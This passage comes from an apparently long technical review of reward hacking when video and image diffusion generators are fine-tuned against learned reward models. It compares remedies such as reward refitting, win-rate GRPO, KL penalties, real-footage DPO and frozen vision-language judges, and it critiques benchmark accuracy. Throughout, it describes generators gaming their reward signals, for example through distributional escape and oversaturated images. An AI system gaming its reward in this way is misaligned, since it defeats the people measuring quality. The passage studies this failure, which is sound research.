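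The last row compares how tightly generated and real latents cluster in the reward head's input features. A value below 1 means that the generated latents are closer together than the real ones. In a larger sample from a run with a frozen reward, only 1.3% of a latent's nearest neighbours came from the other group, so the two groups barely overlapped in these features. The generated latents lay beyond the high-scoring end of the real ones, in a region where the head had no labelled training examples. *CoRe* calls this distributional escape and treats it as the main cause of the failure.

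The table only partly supports that account. At step 0, before training had changed the generator, the head already scored generated latents above real ones, by 0.666 to 0.551. Some of the error was therefore present from the start, as critics of reward models' perception would expect. Training then roughly doubled the gap between the two scores.

The fixed-reward runs also differ from each other in detail. In a separate table, imaging quality had already fallen to 60.0 by step 500, while movement had hardly changed. A training curve for an anchored run shows no clear rise in reward over 2,500 updates. Both tables show a loss of picture quality, but at different times, and only one shows a loss of movement.

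In a comparison of four reward heads, all four eventually failed, though the most accurate lasted longest. Each head read features from a different depth of the generator, and the researchers counted the updates until dynamic degree fell below 30. The most accurate head, which picked the preferred video in 76.4% of held-out pairs, lasted 850 updates. The head with 74.1% accuracy lasted 510 updates, and the one with 71.6% lasted 290. The least accurate head, at 68.2%, lasted 420 updates, longer than the 71.6% head.

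### Why latents may make it faster

*CoRe* argues that skipping the decoder saves computation but makes latent reward models easier to exploit. Latents are continuous, so tiny changes to individual values can move the score, whereas a language model can only swap whole tokens. The generator's latents reach the reward model without passing through the decoder, and the gradient takes a short path back through one denoising step and, here, through features that the two networks share. The damage is easy to miss because it occurs in noisy latents that nobody decodes or inspects.

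This argument is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly because it has no matching run with a reward model that scores pixels. The reward head also uses the generator's features, which change when the generator's weights change, so only the head is frozen. VideoReward and other separate networks don't have that weakness, so the collapse within 100 updates may be weak evidence of how quickly they would fail.

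### Refitting the reward as the generator changes

If the trouble is that the reward model has no labels where the generator now is, an obvious remedy is to keep supplying some. In *CoRe*, each training round begins with ten updates to the reward head, each on fresh output from the generator, followed by one update to the generator. A head that only learned to separate real from generated videos would reward realism rather than quality, and could rely on artifacts that no viewer would notice. The researchers therefore compare three latents for each prompt: a generated one, one from a good real video and one from a poor real video. The head's loss is

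L = −log sigmoid(ℓ_good − ℓ_generated) − 0.5 · log sigmoid(ℓ_good − ℓ_poor)

where ℓ is the score before it is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied twice. The second term forces the head to rank real videos among themselves, which realism alone can't do.

Refitting did not work on its own. In the first attempts, the generator was trained towards a fixed target score of 0.9, and dynamic degree initially rose to between 84 and 90, depending on the learning rate. It then fell to 19.4 by step 750 at the lower rate and to 16.7 by step 450 at the higher one. The refitted head barely separated real from generated latents and scored both at about 0.55, so the generator never reached 0.9 and the loss kept updating it at every step.

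Two changes stopped the collapse. The first replaces the fixed target with the score of the matching real video:

reward term = max(0, ℓ_real − ℓ_generated)

The push disappears once the generated latent scores as high as the real one, which happened on 44% of steps. The second term, a kernel anchor, pulls the features of each generated latent towards those of the real video for the same prompt. The ordinary loss on real videos remains as a third term.

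The next table compares the variants. All except the one in the first row started from the same partly trained checkpoint. The average covers six VBench dimensions.

| Variant | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 | 81.4 |
| Refitting, fixed target | 56.9 | 64.1 | 96.7 | 79.1 |
| Refitting, relative target | 69.4 | 65.9 | 95.9 | 80.8 |
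| Relative target and kernel anchor, stronger | 81.9 | 61.2 | 91.4 | 81.0 |
| Relative target and kernel anchor, weaker | 84.7 | 61.5 | 91.2 | 81.4 |
| Headline result | 86.7 | 64.4 | 92.9 | 84.1 |

The headline result doesn't match any run in the paper's detailed listing. The two closest runs, in the rows above it, have lower averages than the headline result and do no better than the untuned generator. The headline model scores higher than the untuned one on the full VBench total, which covers more dimensions (84.92 against 83.96), and on VBench-2.0 (58.0 against 56.3).

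In the headline results, refitting with anchors preserved movement but not picture quality. Imaging quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4, almost exactly as much as it fell in 1,000 steps against the frozen reward. Subject consistency fell by 3.5 points. The researchers attribute that loss to the extra movement, since still videos stayed as consistent as before while the consistency of moving ones dropped from 0.95 to 0.90. No people judged the videos, so it is unclear whether viewers would consider the extra movement worth the losses in quality and consistency.

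The reward may also contribute little to the extra movement. The researchers say the kernel anchor makes the generator copy the camera and object motion of the real video for each prompt. The relative target works partly by switching the reward off nearly half the time. Both make training safer by making it depend less on the learned score.

Refitting is also limited because it collects no new human judgements. The head learns to score the generator's latest output below a good real video, whatever that output looks like, but it doesn't learn which of two current outputs people would prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that an evaluator and a generator that adapt to each other can settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Refitting without new judgements seems particularly vulnerable to this.

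*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests refitting without human preferences. Its generators animate a starting image, and the rewards come from two discriminators, networks that learn to tell real clips from generated ones. One uses optical flow between neighbouring frames, and the other follows points across the whole clip. The generator trains on real clips and on its own, which are weighted by their advantages. Unlike in *CoRe*, no gradient passes from the reward to the generator.

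Training Stable Video Diffusion on the frozen short-range reward alone raised the average of VBench's motion measures from 85.9 to 91.0. However, the appearance measures fell from 83.7 to 81.6, and the Fréchet video distance, which measures how far generated clips are from real ones, rose from 396 to 503. When training used both rewards and the two loss terms had matched noise levels, refitting the discriminators raised appearance from 82.5 to 83.6 and cut the distance from 460 to 402. The motion measures fell from 89.3 to 87.0, so the overall VBench score stayed the same.

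Refitting again limited the damage and brought appearance almost back to the untuned generator's level. The remaining gains were small. In the main comparison, Ye and colleagues report an overall VBench score of 84.7, up from 84.4.

### How GRPO enlarges small differences

Even when the generator has changed little, GRPO's rescaling can turn nearly useless score differences into a strong training signal. If four images score 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71, the mean is 0.705 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0.20, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.90. Reward saturation makes groups with such close scores more common late in training.

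In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" and regard it as a root cause of reward hacking. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO on two reward models. Under HPSv2, the reward kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated, with a collapse around step 160. Under UnifiedReward, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores varied less within a group, so GRPO amplified its small differences more. That could explain the faster failure, but so could a stronger bias in HPSv2.

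The proposed remedy replaces scores with comparisons. For each prompt, the generator makes eight images, and a vision-language model, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every pair. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. An image that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or about 0.71.

Win rates spread out more than scores, but Wang and colleagues still divide them by the group's standard deviation, which removes much of the extra spread. In the example with four images, each image that scored 0.71 beats two others and has a win rate of 2/3, while the others have a win rate of 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 1/3, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. Using win rates therefore doesn't stop GRPO from turning a trivial gap in scores into a large gap in advantages.

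Using win rates does limit the effect of a single extreme score. If seven of eight images score slightly different values near 0.50 and one scores 0.90, ordinary GRPO gives the high scorer an advantage of about +2.65. With win rates, its advantage is +1.53, because it can't do better than win every comparison. An image that gets a huge score by exploiting a shortcut therefore receives no more advantage than one that wins every comparison by a small margin.

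Wang and colleagues also ran a version that turned UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, which separates the effect of changing the objective from the effect of changing the judge. UniGenBench is their own benchmark, in which Gemini-2.5-Pro checks images against details of the prompt.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
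| None (untuned) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge's win rates | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

The researchers conclude that the relative objective is the key stabilising factor. On UniGenBench, though, it accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points by which the full method beats training on UnifiedReward's scores. Switching to the pairwise judge added the other 5.1. Sample images drift less towards darkness when training uses UnifiedReward's win rates instead of its scores, so the objective may matter more for style than is apparent from these benchmarks.

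PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score all rose when HPSv2 was the reward, even though the sample images were oversaturated, so these benchmarks miss at least this defect. The study used human annotators only to check the UniGenBench judge, which agreed with the majority of them on 83% of 400 verdicts. The claim that the full method avoids hacking therefore rests on sample images and automatic scores.

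Ye and colleagues remove the amplification more directly by not dividing by the standard deviation. The scores of 0.70 and 0.71 would then give advantages of only ±0.005. Wang and colleagues reply that the generator would still learn to maximise an unreliable score, only more slowly. That is true if the score has a consistent bias, but random noise would mostly cancel out over many small updates.

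### Penalties for leaving the original model

The oldest restraint is the KL penalty in the training objective, which penalises the generator for moving away from its original output. If the reward model is reliable near that output, keeping the generator there should keep the scores meaningful.

The right strength for the penalty is hard to know in advance. Jena and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL produced good images with a penalty weight of 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at such values and did best at 0.1. Each setting required a separate training run, which took 32 GPU-hours. They also object that the penalty applies equally to every denoising step, although variety depends mainly on the early ones.

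Their alternative needs no penalty during training. It uses the original model in the early steps of generating an image and gradually shifts to the tuned one. In a user study, this gave better and more varied images than the tuned model alone.

In *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of GRPO with and without a fixed penalty. They tuned HunyuanVideo 1.5 on VideoReward, first with equal weights on its three scores and then with half weight on visual and motion quality. The table gives VideoReward's overall score, which was 0.07 for the untuned generator. SAGE-GRPO is their own method.

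| Method | Equal weights, no penalty | Equal weights, fixed penalty | Alignment-focused, no penalty | Alignment-focused, fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.13 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| CPS | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| SAGE-GRPO | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.12 | 0.29 |

With equal weights, the penalty reduced the reward for all four methods and removed nearly all of CPS's gain. With more weight on text alignment, it kept two runs from finishing below the untuned generator and left CPS unchanged, but it removed about two-thirds of FlowGRPO's gain.

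A lower reward could be a good sign if the lost reward came from hacking. Zheng and colleagues suggest this, writing that the penalty typically improves visual performance. Their held-out scores offer little support, since with equal weights PickScore rose slightly for two methods and fell slightly for the other two.

They propose a moving anchor instead. The current generator periodically becomes the new reference, and a second penalty limits the change from one update to the next. With alignment-focused weights, this gave the highest reward of any run, 0.81, but with equal weights it did no better than the fixed penalty. In a study with 29 people and 32 prompts, viewers preferred the complete method to each of its three rivals in 68% to 86% of comparisons. The study compared whole methods, so it can't show how much the anchor contributed. A moving anchor also protects less than a fixed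 one, because many small permitted changes can take the generator far from where it started.

### Gradients and policy gradients

Some researchers attribute the failure to how the score reaches the generator. Methods such as ReFL and DRaFT pass gradients through the reward model, so the generator learns which changes to an image would raise the score, including changes that no viewer would notice. Policy-gradient methods such as DDPO and GRPO use only the scores of finished outputs, so they can reinforce a shortcut only after it appears in a sample.

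The hypothesis that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking dates back at least to January 2024, when Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues proposed it in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million prompts. Two gradient methods, ReFL and DRaFT, raised the average score from 0.17 to 1.29 and 0.82 respectively, and their own policy-gradient method raised it to 0.85. Human raters compared images for 400 prompts and ranked the policy-gradient method first out of five, DRaFT third and ReFL fourth. Images from ReFL and DRaFT were often overloaded with detail and high-frequency noise.

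ReFL's low rank proves little, because it had raised the reward much further than the other methods. DRaFT is the fairer comparison, since it reached about the same reward as the policy-gradient method. Raters liked DRaFT's images less, and its aesthetic score fell below that of the untuned model. However, the two methods differ in more than their use of gradients, and the experiment didn't isolate that factor. Raters may also simply have preferred images from models that were optimised less, as reward-weighted fine-tuning ranked second after raising the reward only to 0.44.

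Later results show that hacking can occur without reward gradients. Optimising HPSv2 with GRPO ruined FLUX.1-dev's images, and the frozen discriminator in *SHIFT* damaged appearance although it passed no gradient to the generator. Gradients may still speed up the failure. The fastest collapse reported here, within 100 updates, occurred when a latent reward passed gradients directly to the generator.

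### Does every fixed reward fail?

Taken literally, the claim is about optimisation without limit, but developers can stop early. Several fixed rewards had produced better generators by the time training stopped. Human viewers preferred the generator that Liu and colleagues tuned with DPO on VideoReward's judgements. The pairwise judge in *Pref-GRPO* also stayed fixed throughout training, and the researchers saw no decline in the images. Longer training might have exposed the judge's weaknesses, but nobody has shown that it would.

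The restraints mostly delay the failure. In the image experiments with DiNa-LRM, a penalty and smaller updates delayed the point at which the held-out score fell behind the reward. *CoRe* describes a fixed reward as leaving a choice between rapid exploitation and little effective optimisation. A penalty on distance from the generator's original output limits useful changes as well as harmful ones, and the generator has to move away from that output to learn better motion.

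The training loop also can't explain what goes wrong in a particular run. Wang and colleagues trained the same generator with the same algorithm and prompts but different reward models. Optimising for HPSv2 made the images oversaturated, while optimising for UnifiedReward made them dark, so the reward model determined how the images got worse.

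## The view that learned reward models should be left out

If the reward model determines how a generator's output gets worse, one response is to train without one. The generator still needs some indication of which videos are good, and researchers have tried two substitutes. The first is real footage, which needs no judge because a filmed handshake is already a correct handshake. The second is a general vision-language model, which can judge videos without being trained on preference pairs.

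### The case against reward models

Cheng and colleagues use real footage instead of a reward model in RealDPO, their method for improving how people move in generated videos. They give three reasons. Generators can hack reward models. Scoring videos during training takes a lot of computation, because a decoder first has to turn each latent into pixels. And a weighted sum of several scores can hide the one that matters, as in the invented hand-over, where bright lighting outweighed a broken movement.

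The argument about compute applies only to some methods. GRPO scores new videos throughout training, but DPO needs labels only once, before training. A reward model that works on latents also needs no decoder. The other two arguments apply more widely, including to DPO when a reward model's scores determine the winners.

Their example of what a reward model can miss compares real footage with a clip generated by CogVideoX-5B. People could tell that the person in the generated clip moved unnaturally, but VisionReward and VBench's human-action score failed to judge how well the person moved. This is a single pair of videos, so it doesn't show how common the weakness is. The 8,000 pairs in IsoVRBench are much stronger evidence.

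They also argue that the clips generated for a prompt can all be bad, a problem that even a perfect reward model or annotator could not fix. They generated three clips from one prompt, each from different noise, and the limbs went wrong in all three. An annotator choosing among them has to pick a bad clip as the winner. DPO uses only the order of the two videos, so it treats the winner the same way whether it is excellent or just slightly less broken than the loser.

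Still, a slightly less deformed hand is progress, and a method that keeps generating new videos can build on small gains. The argument is most convincing for a fixed set of pairs, and for movements that the generator almost never gets right.

### Real winners and generated losers

RealDPO always uses a real clip as the preferred video and the generator's own attempts at the same scene as the rejected ones. Cheng and colleagues collected the real clips, a dataset called RealAction-5K, from the stock-footage site Pexels. They searched for everyday actions in more than ten categories, such as sport, eating and walking, and used Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, to discard poor or irrelevant videos. People then checked that each remaining clip showed the right action, and another vision-language model generated a detailed caption for it.

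For each caption, the generator makes three losing clips from different noise. It does so once, before training, and the researchers store only the latents. In each training step they add noise to the real and the generated latents, and both the generator and the reference predict the clean latents in a single step. The loss is that of ordinary diffusion DPO, with the real clip as the winner, but its Δ term compares clean latents instead of noise:

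Δ = ‖x − x̂_θ‖² − ‖x − x̂_ref‖²

Here x is the clean latent, x̂_θ is the tuned generator's prediction of it, and x̂_ref is the reference's prediction.

DPO usually keeps the reference fixed. RealDPO moves it a little way towards the current generator at regular intervals:

θ_ref ← 0.996 · θ_ref + 0.004 · θ

After about 170 of these updates, the original weights make up about half of the reference. The loss measures progress relative to the reference, so as the reference catches up, the generator has to keep improving to lower the loss. As with the moving anchor for GRPO, the drawback is weaker protection against drift.

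### A user study with 18 scenes

Ten people judged videos from five versions of CogVideoX-5B on 18 test scenes, each with a text prompt and a starting image. Cheng and colleagues trained two of the versions with learned rewards, one by reward-weighted fine-tuning with LiFT and the other by DPO on generated videos with VideoReward. They also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains on real clips without pairing them with worse ones. The first three columns of figures come from the human judges and the last from VBench.

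| Training | Overall quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealDPO | 73.33 | 71.00 | 77.00 | 55.56 |
| LiFT | 67.34 | 65.00 | 64.33 | 38.89 |
| None (untuned) | 65.56 | 65.56 | 71.89 | 55.56 |
| VideoReward | 61.00 | 57.22 | 68.78 | 50.00 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.22 | 59.11 | 68.44 | 66.67 |

The human scores are probably average ratings expressed as a percentage of the maximum, although the paper describes them as win rates converted from rankings. Ordinary win rates for five methods compared with each other must average 50, because every win for one method is a loss for another, but the overall scores average 65. According to an appendix, the testers instead rated each video from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Ten testers and 18 videos allow a maximum of 900 points, and every overall score matches a whole number of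 points out of 900 to within rounding, such as 660 for RealDPO and 590 for the untuned model.

If so, RealDPO averaged 3.67 out of 5, LiFT 3.37, the untuned model 3.28, VideoReward 3.05 and supervised fine-tuning 2.91. The paper gives no margins of error, and with only 18 scenes, LiFT's lead of 0.09 over the untuned model could easily be due to chance. RealDPO's lead of 0.39 is more substantial.

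Training with one learned reward left the generator scoring below its untuned version, and training with the other left it slightly above. This is weak support for abandoning learned rewards altogether. The two runs also used different training methods, so the gap between them may have little to do with the reward models. LiFT's results were also more mixed than its overall score suggests. Testers rated its match with the text lowest of the five, and its dynamic degree fell by 17 points.

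Supervised fine-tuning came last even though it used real footage, so real clips alone don't explain RealDPO's result. Contrasting them with the generator's own failures seems to matter, as Cheng and colleagues argue. They suggest that fine-tuning without this contrast can overfit, because the generator is trained on the clips as the only correct answer and learns nothing about its own errors.

### What separates a real clip from a generated one

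RealDPO's pairs don't guarantee that the generator learns about movement, because it can lower the loss by learning any consistent difference between real and generated clips. Stock footage has its own lighting, colours and camera work, and its latents may differ from generated ones in ways that no viewer would notice. A generator could learn to match these features and still show an elbow bending the wrong way. DenseDPO found a similar shortcut when the two clips in a pair contained different amounts of real footage, and CoRe included poor-quality real videos in its comparisons to avoid this kind of shortcut.

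RealDPO has no such safeguard, since every real clip wins and every generated clip loses. The testers rated its videos higher for motion, which suggests that the generator learned more than surface appearance. But they also rated them higher for everything else, and a more realistic picture could have influenced those judgements. It would help to add pairs in which a real clip beats a copy of itself with damaged motion, because both clips would have the same surface appearance.

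There are also no real clips of imaginary scenes, such as a dragon landing on a cathedral, and few of the odd combinations of subjects and actions that users often request. RealAction-5K and the 18 test scenes both cover everyday human actions.

Cheng and colleagues used Qwen2-VL to judge motion quality on VBench's broader set of image-to-video prompts, and it gave RealDPO 89.5% and the untuned generator 89.9%. On their own test scenes, RealDPO scored 91.7% and the untuned generator 90.2%, but both versions trained on learned rewards scored 92.0%. The researchers say these results agree with the user study, which overstates the agreement. Either Qwen2-VL can't judge movement well, as they would expect from their own criticism of automatic judges, or the improvement is small and doesn't extend to other scenes.

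### When DPO makes its own winners less probable

RealDPO may also share a weakness of DPO, whose loss can fall while the winner becomes less probable. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

Suppose that training cuts the winner's probability to 37% of its value under the reference and the loser's to 2%. The two log-ratios are then about −1 and −4. With β at 1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05 even though the generator has become less likely to produce either video. The lost probability goes to other outputs, which nobody has compared.

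Xu, Kai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Margin*, found this in video generation. When they tuned the generator VideoCrafter2 with an existing method called VideoDPO, the probabilities of both winners and losers fell during training. To explain why, they worked out how one update on a pair changes the probability of any given video. For the winner, the result is roughly

change in log-probability ∝ (1 − a) · (pull from the winner − push from the loser)

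where a = sigmoid(margin), and the margin is the scaled gap between the winner's and the loser's log-ratios. The pull raises the winner's probability, and the push is meant to lower the loser's. How much of the push reaches the winner depends on how similarly the network treats the two videos, which Xu and colleagues measure by comparing the gradients of its predictions.

When the margin is small, the network tends to treat the two videos alike, so lowering the loser's probability also lowers the winner's. When the margin is large, the factor 1 − a approaches zero. It falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.02 at a margin of 4, so the winner's probability almost stops rising. Xu and colleagues also count this stagnation as likelihood displacement, although the winner's probability need not fall.

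Their remedy reduces the loser's influence on training when the margin is small, and adds a term that keeps raising the winner's probability when the margin is large. It raised the winner's log-probability more than VideoDPO did in 77% of training steps on VideoCrafter2 and in 82% on the much larger Wan2.1-14B. It also outperformed VideoDPO on all eight of the paper's automatic scores for both generators.

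The harm from likelihood displacement is less certain. After VideoDPO training, VideoCrafter2 beat the untuned model on all eight of those scores, even though the winning videos had become less probable. Three of the eight scores come from VideoReward, which had also selected the training pairs, so their rise is partly what the training aimed for. The other five also rose, so videos don't necessarily get worse when the winners become less probable.

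It is also hard to do without a reward model entirely. DPO removes the reward from the loss, but the training data may still depend on it. Xu and colleagues recommend DPO partly because good video reward models are scarce, but they used VideoReward to score four videos for each prompt and took the highest and lowest scorers as winner and loser.

RealDPO does remove it from both. A real clip and a failed imitation probably differ more than two generated clips do, so making the imitation less probable should reduce the real clip's probability less. But such pairs are also easier to separate, so the margin may grow quickly and the training signal fade. The moving reference could counteract this by shrinking the margin again. Cheng and colleagues don't report whether the real clips became more probable during training, so it's unclear whether likelihood displacement occurred.

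### Many questions for a frozen judge

*Diffusion-DRF* takes its reward from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model with frozen weights, instead of training a reward model. The training set has 5,077 real videos with captions and 24,252 yes/no questions.

A language model writes the questions by breaking each caption into parts, such as the objects, their colours and their movements. For a caption about two motorbikes in the rain, one question can be whether the bikes are the right colours and another whether they are travelling in the right direction. Further questions cover physical plausibility and visual quality. For these, the judge sees ten frames of the generated video alongside ten from the real video with the same caption.

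Each question comes with a stored target, which consists of a "yes" or "no" and a short explanation. The loss is the average, over all the words in these targets, of

−log p(next word | frames, question, earlier words)

where p is the probability that the frozen judge assigns. The generator lowers the loss by changing its video so that the judge becomes more likely to give the target answer and explanation. Gradients pass back through the judge, the decoder and the last four denoising steps. This is the direct route that some researchers consider especially prone to reward hacking.

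The researchers tuned Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, the small generator that *CoRe* also used, and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

| Training signal | VBench-2.0 total |
|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 52.99 |
| PickScore | 49.62 |
| VideoReward | 53.55 |
| One yes/no question | 53.70 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the real videos | 53.42 |
| Many questions with explanations, no real videos | 53.15 |
| Many questions with real videos, no explanations | 53.30 |
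| Full method | 55.38 |

Three runs of the full method with different random seeds averaged 55.44, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Its lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the rival methods were run only once each. The full method also raised VBench-2.0's diversity score from 58.6 to 64.4, whereas training with VideoReward lowered it to 52.4 and training with PickScore lowered it to 29.5.

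### What happened over a longer run

*Diffusion-DRF* tracked longer training runs on VBench-2.0. Training with PickScore failed early, training with VideoReward declined after an initial gain, and training on the single yes/no question was also unstable. Only the full method scored higher than the untuned generator throughout. Its best checkpoint came at step 1,500, compared with step 500 for VideoReward.

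The run with the single question best tests whether learned reward models are to blame. It used the same frozen judge as the full method and no reward model, yet it was still unstable, so replacing the reward model was not enough to stabilize it. The researchers argue that one verdict on a whole video is easy to exploit, while many specific questions constrain each other.

The questions, too, produced most of the gain only when combined with real videos and explanations. Without the real videos, the method scored only 0.16 points above the untuned generator, and pairing each caption with an unrelated real video gave almost the same result. Without the explanations, the gain was 0.31. With both, it was 2.39, much more than the two smaller gains combined. The same pattern appeared with 5,000 videos from another collection, where the full method scored 55.15, compared with 53.22 without real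 videos and 53.54 without explanations.

Both alternatives to learned rewards therefore rely on real footage, which limits them to scenes that someone has filmed, at least during training. The footage alone wasn't enough in either case. Supervised fine-tuning on the same real videos added less than half a point here, although it didn't do the damage that Cheng and colleagues observed.

### A frozen judge is still a learned proxy

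Qwen2.5-VL-7B is still a network that learned from data and makes mistakes, even though it was not trained to predict which video people would prefer. General judges did poorly on IsoVRBench's shuffled clips, and this judge sees only 10 of the 49 frames in each generated video. *Diffusion-DRF* warns that the judge's biases towards certain visual styles or groups of people can pass to the generator.

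To build the training set, the researchers began with about 25,000 captioned real videos and kept only those for which the judge answered "yes" to every question. The judge rejected about four in five. Some of the captions may have been wrong, and some of the videos may have had real defects, but a judge that rejects this much real footage is probably often mistaken.

Optimisation eventually exposed the frozen judge's weaknesses too, as critics of fixed rewards would expect. Even with the full method, training collapsed after about 3,000 steps. With longer explanations, averaging more than 100 words, the VBench-2.0 total fell from 54.85 at step 2,000 to 51.89 by step 3,000. The judge held up longer than VideoReward in these experiments, but reaching the best checkpoint took 158 GPU-hours, compared with 50 for VideoReward.

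Part of the improvement on VBench-2.0 may have little to do with the judge. The physics score rose from 48.4 to 56.9, which seems to support including questions about physical plausibility. However, one physics-related score, for how materials behave, rose from 36 to at least 65 under every method compared, including training on PickScore, an image preference model. That increase is therefore poor evidence that the judge taught the generator physics.

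The human evidence is limited to a comparison with the untuned generator. Sixteen annotators each judged how well the videos in 600 pairs matched their prompts. They preferred the tuned generator in 29% of judgements and the untuned one in 17%, and called the rest ties. The researchers didn't ask people to compare this tuned generator with the one tuned on VideoReward. The claim that a frozen judge works better than a learned reward therefore depends on VBench-2.0, which itself relies heavily on vision-language models.

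## Does a more accurate reward model train a better generator?

If reward hacking comes mainly from poor perception or bad labels, a reward model that agrees with people more often should train a better generator. Critics of fixed rewards expect accuracy to help less, because they think a generator can still exploit a better score, only more slowly. The results so far are mixed. In *CoRe*, movement took longest to collapse under the most accurate of four reward heads, but it collapsed later under the least accurate head than under one of the others. In the SoliReward experiments, a gain of less than one point in accuracy came with a much larger improvement in the generator.

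A proper test needs a good measure of accuracy, and the standard benchmarks are not one.

### Accuracy without watching the videos

Developers often report a reward model's accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench or GenAI-Bench. Both contain pairs of videos that different generators made from the same prompt, with a human judgment on each pair. VideoGen-RewardBench, which Liu and colleagues released with VideoReward, has more than 26,500 pairs from 12 generators. GenAI-Bench is much smaller and covers 10 generators.

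Some of these generators are far better than others. On VideoGen-RewardBench, Kling 1.5 wins 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 wins 16.8%. Li and colleagues, who built IsoVRBench, therefore tested how well the names of the two generators predict the human verdict, without using the videos. They split each benchmark into five parts. For every pair in one part, they checked which of the two generators had won more of their head-to-head comparisons in the other four parts, and predicted that its video would win.

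| Human-labelled pairs | Generator names only | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0, four dimensions | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

The last row uses human preferences between videos from the four generators that VBench-2.0 covers.

The comparison slightly favours the predictor, because it learned from the same annotators' judgments of the same generators. Two versions of UnifiedReward also clearly beat it on GenAI-Bench. If Kling's videos are usually better, even a perfect judge will usually choose them, so these benchmarks can't distinguish a reward model that judges each video from one that recognises Kling's style and has learned that Kling tends to win.

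All the videos in a GRPO group come from one generator. A reward model that only recognised generators would therefore give them all the same score, and the generator would learn nothing, even if the reward model were 77% accurate.

No real reward model is that crude, but VideoReward shows some signs of using the shortcut. On the VBench-2.0 pairs, people chose Sora's videos in 61.9% of comparisons and CogVideo's in 28.1%. VideoReward's scores imply rates of 47.9% and 40.9%, which shrinks the gap from about 34 percentage points to 7. According to Li and colleagues, VideoReward overrated the two generators included in its training data, Kling and CogVideo, and underrated the two that were not, Sora and HunyuanVideo. They calculate that with only four generators, this pattern would appear by chance one time in eight.

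### Why published rankings missed frame order

The other parts of IsoVRBench help explain why none of the five published benchmarks predicted accuracy on shuffled clips. GenAI-Bench ranks the nine reward models in exactly the same order as a test of telling a strong generator's video from a weaker one's (a rank correlation of 1.00). The correlation is 0.87 when the weaker generator is replaced by a still weaker one. Frame order seldom decides which of two generators' videos people prefer, so a reward model can do well on such comparisons without using frame order.

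Reward models also rank differently on the two abilities within IsoVRBench. PickScore was the best of the eleven models at telling stronger generators from weaker ones, averaging 81.3%, but came eighth on shuffled clips. VideoReward came eighth at comparing generators and first on shuffled clips.

Benchmarks of temporal understanding have a different limitation. TempCompass gives a model one video and has it choose between two captions. Its ranking of models is closest to the ranking on edited prompts (0.80), where a model has to notice that a video doesn't match its text. A model can evidently do this well without being able to tell which of two videos has its frames in order.

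Published rankings may carry some information about motion. Across nine models, the ranking on VideoGen-RewardBench has a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on held frames. A single correlation that large would be unusual by chance, but Li and colleagues computed 40, and a couple that large would be expected even if none were real.

### One generator, three reward models

Li and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether a more accurate reward model trains a better generator. They used GRPO to tune Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, a generator with about 5 billion parameters, on VideoReward and on the two reward models they had trained on altered pairs. IsoVRM-Q2 used no human labels, and IsoVRM-VR started from VideoReward.

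Each run sampled eight videos per prompt and gave text alignment twice the weight of visual or motion quality. A KL penalty kept the generator close to a reference model that was updated every 10 steps.

After 300 training steps, raters compared the three generators' videos on 80 new prompts. The human win frequency is the share of a generator's comparisons that it won, so 50% means no advantage. MJ-Bench-Video is another set of human preferences, with only 116 pairs here. The VBench-2.0 accuracies cover many more pairs than those in the earlier table, which is why VideoReward's figure is higher here.

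| | Untuned | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward model's accuracy (%)** | | | | |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | – | 73.2 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| GenAI-Bench | – | 69.9 | 67.9 | 68.2 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | – | 66.4 | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| VBench-2.0 human pairs | – | 56.3 | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| Shuffled clips | – | 60.8 | 84.9 | 89.5 |
| **Tuned generator** | | | | |
| VBench-2.0 total | 47.3 | 49.0 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
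| Human win frequency (%) | – | 43.3 | 55.4 | 51.2 |

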